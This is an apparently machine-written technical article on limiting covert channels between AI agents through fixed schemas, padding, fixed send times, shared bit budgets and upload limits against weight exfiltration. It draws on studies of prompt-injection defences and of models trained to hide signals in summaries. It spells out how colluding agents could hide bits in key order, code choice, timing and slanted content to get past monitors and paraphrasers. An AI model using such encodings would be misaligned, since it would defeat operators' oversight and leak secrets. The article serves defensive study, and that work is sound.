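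The gateway should fill in every value it can compute from the input or its own records, such as the number of open issues, the agent's name and the time. Lampson's customer did the same with the bill. Standard JSON Schema accepts unlisted fields unless the designer forbids them, so an apparently strict schema may let a sender add extra fields.

If a message does not fit the schema, the gateway should reject it rather than repair it. Tailor gives the example of a sender who writes "notify" where the permitted action is "report". In one passage of the paper, the schema rejects the unsupported name, but in another, the name becomes "report" in the accepted message. Repair also closes the channel, but it relies on a guess about what the sender meant, and the receiver may act on that guess. Silent repair also hides the attempt from the operator.

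Rejection can carry a little information. If the receiver notices that a message is missing, the sender can signal one more value by deliberately breaking the schema. The gateway should record the reason for each rejection where the operator can see it but the receiver can't. Otherwise, the sender could also signal by choosing which reason to trigger.

For a record with four statuses, three priorities and a confidence score from 0 to 100, all chosen independently, the capacity is

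log2(4 × 3 × 101) = log2 1,212 = 10.2 bits

The confidence score accounts for almost two-thirds of this, although a receiver rarely needs to distinguish 83 from 84. With three confidence levels, the capacity is

log2(4 × 3 × 3) = log2 36 = 5.2 bits

Leaking a 256-bit key takes 25 messages with the first design and 50 with the second. Only the first design allows a single message to identify one missile silo among 1,000.

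In the example status message, sorting the keys and removing optional spaces left room for 110 hidden bits. Replacing the free-text note with one of eight codes reduces this to 13 bits: 3 for the code, 4 for the number of log lines, 4 for the time slot and 2 for the issue listed first. Leaking a key then takes 20 messages instead of three. A cautious sender loses less capacity, because it was hiding far fewer than 100 bits in the note. But the 3-bit limit on the code does not depend on how cautious the sender is or how well a detector works.

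One free-text field can undo all this. Suppose a developer adds a "comment" of up to 20 tokens to the 5.2-bit record, for cases the other fields don't cover. At one bit per token, the comment adds 20 bits, nearly four times the capacity of the other fields combined. A sender that doesn't care how the comment reads can encode 17 bits per token, so 16 tokens are enough for a 256-bit key. A field called "reason" or "ticket_id" is just as dangerous if it accepts any string. Telling the model to leave the comment empty unless necessary does not reduce the maximum capacity.

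### Typed answers in agent systems

The idea of making an AI safer by limiting its answers is older than language-model agents. In the 2010s, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed restricting an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, to a short list of answers. He worried that a highly capable oracle could manipulate its readers through what it wrote, and choosing from a short list would give it much less opportunity to do so.

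Microsoft researchers have used a similar restriction against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page for an agent to read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner that decides which tools an agent calls. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. It stores untrusted text in variables, so the planning model sees only the variable's name. To get information from the text, the planner specifies the type of answer it will accept and queries a second model that has no access to tools.

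FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, with booleans lowest, then values from a fixed list, then strings. A policy can then let a boolean, but not a string, drawn from untrusted text influence an important action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. FIDES can do this in five steps:

1. The planner fetches the emails and stores their text in a variable.
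2. The isolated model reads the text and answers true or false: is there a meeting request?
3. The planner looks at this answer and decides whether to continue.
4. The isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A malicious email can cause a wrong answer in step 2, but it can't give the planner new instructions. It can still put false details into the calendar, because the data from step 4 is not limited to one bit. An operator that wants to protect the calendar has to restrict that data too.

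The email's author is the sender and the planning model is an unwitting receiver, but the capacity calculation is the same as for two colluding agents. The types limit how much information each answer can carry, but they don't limit the total. In FIDES, a combination of two booleans still has the type boolean, so 256 true-or-false answers could each satisfy the policy and together carry an encryption key. To limit a covert channel, the operator also has to count the answers. The formal guarantee does not cover information carried by the order or timing of tool calls.

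Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. It blocked every attack when its policies were switched on. But they left constrained decoding out of the tested planner because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the result is stronger evidence for the labels and hidden variables than for the typed answers.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes how to add information-flow labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

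### Admitting a message only after every check

Tailor's protocol, CLBC, published in February 2026, combines a schema with several earlier defences. The agent reduces what it wants to communicate to a small structured record. A fixed procedure then turns the record and a public random seed into the message text, so the agent doesn't choose the wording. A verifier puts the whole message into standard form, including its metadata and tool calls, and checks that:

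1. it refers to the current policy;
2. its seed follows the public schedule;
3. its hash links it to the previous admitted message;
4. its record fits the schema;
5. its other fields are in standard form;
6. its proof is valid.

The proof shows that the message follows from the permitted input, the seed and the record. It can be a cryptographic proof or a signed statement from secure hardware. The verifier rejects a message that fails any check and logs which check it failed. The public seed serves the same purpose as a committed seed.

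Tailor also compared simpler defences. Decoder advantage is again the decoder's lead over the best fixed guess. Utility is a score from 0 to 1, and exact success is the share of tasks that the agents completed exactly.

| Defence | Decoder advantage | Utility | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw messages) | 0.315 | 0.705 | 0.625 |
| Audit only | 0.315 | 0.705 | 0.625 |
| Paraphrase | 0.241 | 0.704 | 0.597 |
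| Sanitise | 0.181 | 0.800 | 0.748 |
| Overseer with fixed rules | 0.000 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| Schema only | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.833 |

Auditing changed nothing because it records messages without blocking any. The schema removed the measurable signal and gave the best utility. Part of the improvement may come from Tailor's definition of utility, which includes correct formatting and policy compliance. But exact success also rose, from 62.5% to 83.3%, so the schema probably helped the agents with the tasks themselves.

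The decoder advantage of zero applies only to the senders and decoders in these tests. A schema that permits more than one message can still carry hidden bits. Even an advantage of exactly zero does not prove that nothing leaked. Suppose an auditing agent finds fraud in 10% of cases, and a hidden signal raises the receiver's estimate for one case to 40%. The receiver's best guess is still "no fraud", so the decoder gains no advantage, even though the receiver has learned that fraud is four times as likely as usual in that case.

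Tailor's comparison used small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on constructed tasks such as planning and negotiation, so the figures may not carry over to stronger agents. It also has no results for the full protocol, so it doesn't show how much the proofs add beyond a schema.

With a proof for every message, Tailor's median delay was 27.5 seconds per turn, so an exchange of 100 messages would take about 46 minutes. Tailor also tested proving about one message in six, and the messages without proofs then took a median of 0.33 milliseconds. The verifier still applies its other checks to every message, but a sender that can predict which messages need a proof can use the others to break the rules that only a proof would enforce. For a simple status record, an operator may prefer the schema and standard form alone, because these limit covert capacity with almost no delay.

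### What a fixed format costs in accuracy

Researchers have disagreed about whether fixed formats make models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested formats such as JSON and concluded that format restrictions significantly reduce performance, particularly in reasoning. Will Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the structured generation company .txt. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* found the reply convincing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where poor prompts and unfair comparisons explained most of the loss, but argued that the format itself can also reduce performance.

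Lee and colleagues tested this more systematically in April 2026. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Asking for the format without enforcing it lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. With token masking as well, the loss was 2.3 to 8.7 points, so most of it came from the request rather than the masking.

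The request did not lower the average scores of three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Masking was safe for them in JSON, but not always in other formats. When the software enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholder sentences instead of doing the calculation. An operator should therefore test the exact format it plans to enforce.

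*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a very different result for one of the same models. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. The two studies used different schemas, which probably explains much of the difference. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step, all inside the JSON record.

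Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing this record, which caused much of its loss. When told to cover the same points in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points, and the loss remained when Fan gave it four times as many tokens. Fan concludes that a format does the most harm when the task is already near the limit of what a model can do. Even the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a mathematics competition, or seven problems out of 133.

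The effect seems to be small for extracting facts from a document, which needs less reasoning. Using 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues compared putting the schema only in the prompt with also having the provider enforce it. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. This is weak evidence because the test covered only three models and one kind of source. It also doesn't compare JSON with prose, since the models wrote JSON in both settings.

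Field names also influence the values that follow them, because each key becomes part of the text the model is continuing. Le renamed the key "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" and changed nothing else. On primary-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 81% to 89%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 61% to 48%.

An operator can choose whichever key names give the best results, since a key that is the same in every message carries no hidden bits. The operator should retest them after changing models. The sender must not choose the key names, because they would then be another free-text field.

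### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The two-field schema in these studies would not be safe for a restricted channel. Its "reasoning" field improves the answer by giving the model space to work, but it also gives the sender as much free text as a comment would. Removing the field can greatly reduce accuracy if the model has nowhere else to reason. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, the model wrote only the call's arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

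The solution is to let the model reason in text that never reaches the receiver, and to produce the record afterwards. Fan tested the accuracy benefit by having models solve each problem in prose before writing JSON:

| Model | Prose only (%) | JSON from the start (%) | Prose, then JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
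| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

Haiku and GPT-4o mini recovered at least 80% of what they had lost. Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from using two calls, the first to answer in prose and the second to convert the answer. On the open-weight models, using two calls improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it significantly in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but reduced it in 11. The second call adds delay and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

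On a secure message path, the gateway forwards only the finished record. However long or varied the model's reasoning is, a record with 36 permitted versions carries at most 5.2 bits. This cap holds even if the sender steers its reasoning towards a particular record. But the operator must keep the reasoning out of any log, shared memory or error report that the receiver can read. Longer reasoning also delays the record, so the sender can still signal through timing.

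### What a closed list cannot express

Closed lists work best for messages whose possible contents the designer knows in advance, such as statuses, votes, approvals and routine alerts. They cannot express a new kind of fault, the reason a plan failed, a quotation from a customer or program code. If no entry on the list fits, a model that has to choose one will send a misleading message.

The operator can include an "other" code that passes the case to a person or a trusted system with access to the original data. This code still counts as one of the eight, and the receiver gets no free text. If the same kind of case keeps coming up, the operator can add a code for it.

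Lengthening the list adds little capacity, because each doubling adds only one bit. A choice from 1,024 codes carries 10 bits, a tenth of the original note's 100, and a list of that size could cover most faults of a well-understood machine. However, a longer list is more likely to contain several codes that fit the same situation, and a sender can signal by choosing among them without writing anything false.

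Messages can still include log lines if the sender gives only a line number and the gateway copies that line from the log. With 10,000 lines to choose from, the number carries up to 13.3 bits, however long the line is. The log must come from a source the sender can't write to. Otherwise, the sender could put a hidden message in the log and point the receiver to it.

Program code and detailed analysis can't be usefully reduced to a short list of allowed values. An operator can send such work separately to a trusted system that runs the code or reads the analysis and returns only a coded result. If the receiving agent needs the full text, the schema can fix the fields around it, but the text itself remains a large covert channel.

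## Limiting the length, number and timing of messages

A schema restricts what a message can contain, but the sender can still signal through how much it sends and when. In the example status message, the number of attached log lines and the choice of time slot account for 8 of the 13 bits that the sender can still hide under the schema. Fixing both leaves 5 bits.

Limits also cap the total leak, whatever code the sender uses, and the operator doesn't have to detect anything. A sender that can transmit only n bits can't hide more than n bits. For example, a note of at most 15 tokens can carry at most about 254 bits, even if the sender picks every token freely. One such note can't hold a 256-bit key, but two can, so the operator has to limit the number of messages as well as their length.

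### Fixing the length

A maximum length still lets a sender signal by choosing any shorter length. The table shows the effect of different rules on a message of up to 4,096 bytes, assuming all lengths are equally common.

| Rule | Possible lengths | Hidden bits | Average padding (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 4,096 bytes | 4,096 | 12 | 0 |
| Maximum of 2,048 bytes | 2,048 | 11 | 0 |
| Pad to the next of four sizes | 4 | 2 | 512 |
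| Pad everything to 4,096 bytes | 1 | 0 | 2,048 |

Halving the maximum removes only 1 bit, while four fixed sizes remove 10 and waste much less space than a single size.

The gateway has to add the padding itself and use the same filler every time. If the sender chose the filler, 2,048 bytes of it could carry 16,384 hidden bits. Any compression has to come before the padding, because compressing a padded message makes its length depend on its contents again.

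Padding hides a message's length from an eavesdropper who sees only the size of encrypted messages, but not from a colluding recipient, who decrypts the message and can tell where the real text ends. Against such a recipient, the content itself needs a fixed length. For the status message, the gateway could always attach the three most recent log lines, so the sender can't choose how many to include or which ones. Alfredo Metere lists message size as a possible carrier in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* but reports no test of a defence against it.

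### Fixing the send time

The status message can go out in any of 16 time slots. If each slot lasts one second, a gateway could handle the send time in these ways:

| Rule | Hidden bits | Average added wait |
|---|---|---|
| Send immediately | 4 | 0 seconds |
| Add a random delay of 0 to 15 seconds | Just under 1 | 7.5 seconds |
| Hold until the end of each 4-second block | 2 | 1.5 seconds |
| Send once, at the end of the 16 seconds | 0 | 7.5 seconds |

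Random delay leaves almost a full bit because the sender can choose to use only the earliest and latest slots. Suppose the slots are numbered from 0 to 15 and each message is delayed by 0 to 15 slots. A message sent in slot 0 arrives between slots 0 and 15, and one sent in slot 15 arrives between slots 15 and 30. The receiver is unsure only when a message arrives in slot 15, which happens one time in 16. A fixed release time adds the same average wait and removes the signal.

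Rounding can also leave more of a timing channel than it seems to. Suppose a gateway releases messages every 10 seconds, and the sender signals with gaps of 2 or 8 seconds between messages. If the first message arrives at a random moment, the short gap crosses a release time in 20% of cases and the long gap in 80%, so the receiver still learns about 0.28 bits from each gap. When Metere tested rounding, about a fifth of the timing channel remained. With a fixed cadence, his receiver did no better than chance.

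Requiring at least one interval between messages stops a sender from signalling with short gaps, but the sender can still skip an interval, and the receiver will notice the silence. Filler messages hide the silence from an eavesdropper, but a colluding recipient can recognise them as filler. The operator can instead require a record in every interval and add a "no change" value to the schema, which is then counted in the record's capacity like any other value. This also fixes the number of messages. Otherwise, a sender that may send between 0 and 15 messages an hour can signal 4 bits an hour through the count alone.

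The interval should be longer than the slowest honest response, including any hidden reasoning. Otherwise, a model can deliberately miss a deadline by thinking for longer. If a record is late, the gateway can send a standard "no record" value, but this still gives the sender one more alternative to signal with.

An operator can also make it harder for the receiver to measure time. A 1993 guide from the US National Computer Security Center, one of *The Rainbow Books*, describes "fuzzy time", which randomises the relationship between the clock a program sees and real time. Fuzzy time slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%. A gateway could remove exact arrival times from messages before the receiving agent reads them, but this would work only if the agent had no other clock.

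### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Replies can leak information through their timing even if they have no content. The US Naval Research Laboratory studied this in networks where messages may travel from a low security level to a high one, but no information may travel back. The low-level sender needs an acknowledgement to confirm that its message arrived. If the high-level side controls when the acknowledgement is sent, it can encode hidden bits in the delay.

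Immediately acknowledging every message removes the signal but makes the system less reliable. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a low-level payroll database that resets employees' weekly hours after notifying a high-level payroll program. An automatic reply doesn't confirm that the notification got through, so the database may delete the old hours before the payroll program has read them.

Adding noise has a drawback too. In another of their examples, a database applies an update only if all 15 users accept it, and a high-level user signals by accepting or refusing. The system can obscure this signal by making refusals more common. Their formulas imply that if each user refuses at random 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt, but a legitimate update then needs 4.9 attempts on average.

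The laboratory's answer was a device called the Pump, which Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, describe as a single hardware box between the two networks. It works as follows:

1. The low-level system sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer that survives a power failure.
3. It sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay based on a moving average of the high-level side's recent activity.
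4. It forwards the message separately and deletes its copy once the high-level system has confirmed receipt.

The moving average slows the sender when the receiver is slow, which keeps the buffer from filling up. It also lets a faint signal through, since the high-level side can still influence the average. If the average covered 20 acknowledgements, delaying one by a second would shift it by only 0.05 seconds, and the random part of the delay would obscure much of that. The design accepts this small leak in exchange for reliable, fast delivery. The laboratory later built the device, as Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in *The Pump*.

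The Pump suits only applications that need very little information back. An agent could use it to file reports with a confidential reviewer, but only if the agent doesn't need the reviewer's answer.

### A shared budget

Some message paths can't follow a fixed timetable. An operator can still cap their total leakage with a leaky-bucket budget, which works like an allowance. Each recipient has a bucket of bits that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Every message uses up some of these bits, and the gateway delays or blocks messages when too few are left. With a bucket of B bits and a refill rate of r, the most a recipient can receive in time t is

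B + r × t

Suppose the bucket holds 60 bits and refills at 15 bits an hour, and each status record uses 5 bits. The sender can send 12 records at once and then three an hour. In eight hours it can leak at most 180 bits, and leaking a 256-bit key takes about 13 hours.

The limit holds only if the gateway counts enough bits against it for each message. Metere's monitor counts the bits its scanner estimates, which is 6 per character for a block of base64, a common way to write data as text. But the scanner may give a low estimate for a message that hides bits in ordinary word choices. It is safer to count every message at its full capacity, such as 5 bits for each status record.

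Separate budgets fail if recipients pool what they receive. Ten recipients, each with the budget above, could collect 1,800 bits in eight hours, enough for seven keys. A sender that can message new addresses can get round the limit even more easily, because each new address starts with a full bucket. The operator therefore needs an approved list of recipients and one shared budget for everyone who might cooperate.

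The same problem arises with many instances of one model. If 100 instances have access to the same key, each can use its agent number to select which part to send. Together, one 5-bit record from each carries 500 bits, so the key can leak in a single round. The budget has to cover every instance with access to the secret. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* likewise adds up the rates of channels that run in parallel, although the official criteria of the time did not require this.

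But a shared budget can become a covert channel. One agent can signal by using up the budget or leaving it alone, and someone receiving another agent's messages can read the signal from whether they arrive late. The 1993 guide calls this a resource-exhaustion channel, and one remedy it gives is to divide the resource into fixed parts. The operator can give each agent a fixed share of the budget, but whatever an agent doesn't use is wasted.

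### How many bits to allow

US security guidance once set general thresholds for the speed of covert channels. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the Defense Department's criteria for trusted computer systems, rated more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Less than 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, systems were to be able to record the use of channels faster than 1 bit in ten seconds. The guideline allowed slow channels because closing them could greatly reduce performance for legitimate users.

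The later guide in *The Rainbow Books* points out that no specific policy justified these numbers. It recommends choosing a limit according to what the system protects, and gives two examples. In the first, a system holds 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks 18 images an hour, which is less than 0.2% of the collection, so the guide considers the threat negligible. In the second, a system uses 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in less than 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking a key would take longer than the session.

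An operator can calculate a budget for a 256-bit key in the same way. If the sender issues a status record every 20 minutes and each one carries 5 hidden bits, it leaks 120 bits in eight hours. If the operator then replaces the key, the receiver still lacks 136 bits, far too many to guess. The sender must also lose access to the old key at that point, or it can leak the remaining bits later and the receiver can decrypt recorded traffic. This kind of budget can't protect a yes-or-no secret, because the secret fits into the first record.

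### Upload limits for model weights

Model weights are much easier to protect with a limit, because a thief has to move so much data. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) sets out this idea. If a data centre can send out only a certain amount of data, even an intruder who controls every server inside it can't send more. The difficulty is setting the limit low enough to stop the theft but high enough for customers to receive their answers.

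Greenblatt proposed dividing the service between two data centres, an inner one that holds the valuable model and an outer one that deals with customers. Both also hold a weaker model whose loss the company could tolerate, and they use it to compress the answers. In arithmetic coding, a token to which the weak model assigns 99% probability takes only about 0.014 bits, so predictable text needs very little data. Prompts, hidden reasoning and rejected drafts never have to leave the inner centre.

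One example is a future model with weights of 100 terabytes that writes a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, those 800 trillion tokens would compress to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. In an experiment by Fabien Roger with small open models, compression reached less than 1 bit per token, but 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights.

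The upload limit also needs physical protection. Greenblatt suggests a building with one entrance, several independent devices that count outgoing data, and cables that can't carry more than the permitted rate. He estimates about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply prevent any theft that doesn't involve breaching the building, and about a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence. An intruder could still use the model without copying it, and message timing could carry some extra data.

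The total amount of text is the weakest part of the forecast, because a large provider's daily output is now close to the size of a model. By a rough estimate, OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, while a frontier model takes up one or more terabytes. If a limit allows all this text through uncompressed, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in a day. The intruder would have to copy it more slowly than that, because using the whole connection would cut off every customer and alert the company.

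*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing how far a provider could compress legitimate text and so tighten the limit. The last column below applies the paper's results to a provider that sends a terabyte of text a day and an intruder who uses the entire allowance to steal a one-terabyte model.

| How answers leave the data centre | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Days to copy the model |
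|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 |
| Compressed with a general model | 0.18 | 6 |
| Compressed with a model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 11 |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 0.034–0.039 | 26–29 |
| Replaced by ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006–0.0037 | 270–1,670 |

The rows come from different kinds of text. The general and topic-adapted models compressed ordinary chatbot conversations, while the brief rewrites were solutions to competition mathematics problems. Thieves can also compress model weights, which would shorten all these times.

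The last method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A stronger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner data centre, because a copy of Haiku inside can generate the same questions. Both copies must produce identical text, so the arithmetic noise that complicates replay can also break this scheme.

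Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the exchange corrected 23–72% on the easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the harder ones. These figures overstate what ten bits from Opus can achieve. Opus could see the correct solution when it answered, and the 72% comes from only 12 problems. Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions, and compared with that baseline, Opus's answers added at most 9 percentage points on any of the eight benchmarks and lowered the result on two. Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing the full answer instead whenever the exchange fails, which would reduce the average saving.

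The method could also restrict messages between agents. If a trusted small model writes the message and an untrusted strong model contributes only ten yes-or-no answers, the strong model can hide at most 10 bits in it. Sending a 256-bit key would then take at least 26 messages. This is much slower than using free text but still feasible for agents that communicate often.

A limit designed for weights gives almost no protection to a key:

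| Upload limit (bits per second) | Time to leak a terabyte | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 5 years | 5 milliseconds |
| 100 | 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 | 250,000 years | 4.3 minutes |
| 0.1 | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |

A company that needs to protect both can limit uploads from the data centre and set a much lower limit on each path that a key could leak through.

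### What the limits cost

Delay is the main drawback of a fixed cadence. With one message every 20 minutes, an exchange of 100 messages takes about 33 hours, so this rate suits routine reports but not a conversation. Metere leaves his fixed cadence off by default for this reason. Delays do less harm if they affect only rare events. The 1993 guide suggests delaying error replies, because this slows a sender that signals through errors but has little effect on honest programs, which seldom cause them. A gateway could treat rejected messages the same way.

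In the earlier example, padding every message to one size means that half of the traffic is padding. The extra bandwidth may be cheap, but a receiving model that has to read the padding also uses computing time on it. If eavesdroppers are the only concern, a gateway at the receiving end can remove the padding before the model reads the message.

Truncating a message to fit a length limit can change its meaning. If the gateway cuts off "Restart the server after the backup has finished" after three words, the receiver may restart the server too early. The gateway should reject a message that is too long instead of truncating it, and the model should be given the limit before it starts writing.

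Short messages leave less room for explanation, even when they are complete. The brief rewrites in the compression study were about a quarter of the original length. Rinberg and colleagues found that choosing the most compressible answers had little effect on accuracy, but they didn't measure clarity or completeness. They warn that such selection may penalise text that is long for good reason, such as a teaching explanation. A length limit may also remove reasoning that a person needs to check an agent's decision.

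Urgent messages are the hardest to accommodate. If messages go out every 20 minutes, a warning about a failing disk waits 10 minutes on average, but letting the agent send an alarm at any time reopens the timing channel. A single alarm per day, timed to the second, can carry about 16 bits, and rounding its time to the minute still leaves about 10. It is safer for a separate monitor, such as the disk's own sensor, to raise the alarm according to a fixed rule. If only the agent can recognise the emergency, it can alert a human operator over a path that the receiving agent can't observe.

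## Signals carried by the choice of content

Even when its length and send time are fixed, the status message can carry 5 hidden bits, with 3 in the choice among eight codes and 2 in the choice of which open issue comes first. Both are choices of content, so the sender can use them without any control over the message's form and without writing anything false.

Suppose an agent reviews a change to a program and finds that it has thorough tests but slows down start-up. The review can open with either point. If the agent and its receiver have agreed that a strength means 0 and a weakness means 1, the opening carries one hidden bit. Replay shows no mismatch if the model itself chose the opening. Canonicalisation has to keep the two openings distinct because they mean different things, and a schema with a "first point" field has to permit both. Padding and fixed timetables affect only the size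 and timing of the output.

A longer review offers more choices. If the agent has found eight true points and reports any three of them in any order, it can write 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 different reviews, which can carry 8.4 bits. Sorting the three points leaves 56 selections, or 5.8 bits. Reporting all eight in a fixed order would remove the channel, but only if someone other than the agent could establish that there are exactly eight.

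An honest sender has no choice about the content of some messages. A temperature report, for example, has one correct value, which the gateway could read directly from the sensor. Operators use an agent for decisions that no simple program can make, such as which fault matters most or which plan to follow. These decisions often have several acceptable outcomes, and a choice among M of them can carry up to log2 M hidden bits.

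### A lower bound on the leak

Tailor states this as a theorem about what remains after a protocol has fixed everything except the content. Let A be the information the sender may use, R the public randomness, and M the number of contents that the policy accepts. The secret S is equally likely to have any of M values. The sender and receiver number the acceptable contents from 1 to M, and the sender picks the content Z whose number matches the secret. The leak is

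I(S; Z | A, R) = H(S | A, R) − H(S | Z, A, R)

The first term on the right is the receiver's uncertainty about the secret before the message arrives, log2 M bits. The second is the uncertainty afterwards, which is close to zero if the receiver almost always reads the content correctly. The leak is therefore about log2 M bits.

The leak is at most log2 M, because the remaining uncertainty is never negative, and it reaches that value only if the receiver makes no errors. Tailor prints the result as strictly greater than log2 M, which is impossible. A few errors reduce the leak only slightly. If there are four acceptable contents and the receiver misreads 1% of transmissions, the leak is at least 1.90 of the 2 bits by Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to uncertainty.

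No protocol that lets the sender choose freely among M contents can guarantee a leak smaller than this lower bound. Individual agents may still leak less, and an honest agent leaks nothing because it chooses without regard to the secret.

The sender and receiver also have to number the contents in the same way. This is easy when the status message lists all four issues and only the order varies. It is harder when the receiver sees one chosen plan and has to guess which others were available. A code based on a recognisable property, such as whether a review opens with a strength or a weakness, avoids this problem because the receiver doesn't need to know the alternatives. But if honest reviews open with a strength 90% of the time, a cautious sender that keeps to this frequency can hide only 0.47 bits in the opening.

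Tailor also measured decoder advantage, the lead over the best fixed guess, separately for six kinds of task. The table shows five of them.

| Task family | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.02 | 92% |
| Multi-agent decision | 0.04 | 98% |
| Tool use | 0.13 | 60% |
| Planning | 0.35 | 67% |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | 84% |

If the hidden state had two equally likely values, an advantage of 0.35 would mean that the decoder was right about 85% of the time and learned 0.38 bits per message. With an advantage of 0.02, it would learn less than 0.002 bits. Tailor attributes the weak results in planning and tool use to the larger number of acceptable choices, which fits the theorem. An average over all six families would hide the difference, so an operator has to test each kind of task separately.

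Summaries can still carry a covert signal despite the low figure for summarisation, because the writer has many choices about what to include and how to present it. Other researchers have trained models to signal through these choices and recovered the signal every time.

Tailor also built an attacker that searches for ways to encode a secret in message content, keeping those that leak the most without making the messages less useful. Once the protocol had closed the channels in the message's form, the search quickly moved to the choice of content and to details of tool calls. The decoder's advantage never exceeded 0.05, but the worst-case leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, or log2 6, the capacity of a free choice among six contents. It is safer to plan for the higher estimate.

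### Why rewriting does not help

Paraphrasing works well against codes that depend on wording. An early test in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) found that good paraphrasing limited simple schemes to an average of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. But a paraphraser has to preserve the meaning, so it also preserves any signal that is part of the meaning.

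Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested this kind of signal with loan applications. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) A model summarised each application, then in a separate run decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers defined the correct decision as granting the loan to every English applicant and refusing every Welsh one, but they did not allow the summary to mention nationality. The financial details pointed to the correct decision only about 70% of the time, so a model could do better only if the summary carried a hidden signal.

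Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained to hide the applicant's nationality in six ways, two using formatting, two using wording and two using content. An untrained copy of the model then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each method twice, once with mild instructions to keep all details and once with harsh instructions to disrupt every possible hidden channel while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the trained model still gave the correct answer.

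| How the summary signalled nationality | Original | Mild rewriting | Harsh rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted list | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or one with invented gaps | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

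The content signals, shown in the last two rows, survived almost intact. In the last row, a summary might present a degree as a sign of earning potential if the applicant is English and as overqualification if the applicant is Welsh. A rewriter that turned one into the other would have changed the summary's meaning.

The signal that relies on invented gaps is easier to stop. Summaries of Welsh applicants included complaints that information about credit history, collateral or savings was missing, although the application form had never asked for it. A schema with fixed headings would leave no place for such complaints, and comparing the summaries with the form would expose them. Neither measure would stop the unfavourable reading of a real degree, because that is a matter of judgement.

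Harsh rewriting may not have removed the signal carried by the choice between "employment" and "job". The receiver was right 38% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%, so a receiver that noticed the pattern could reverse its reading and be right 62% of the time.

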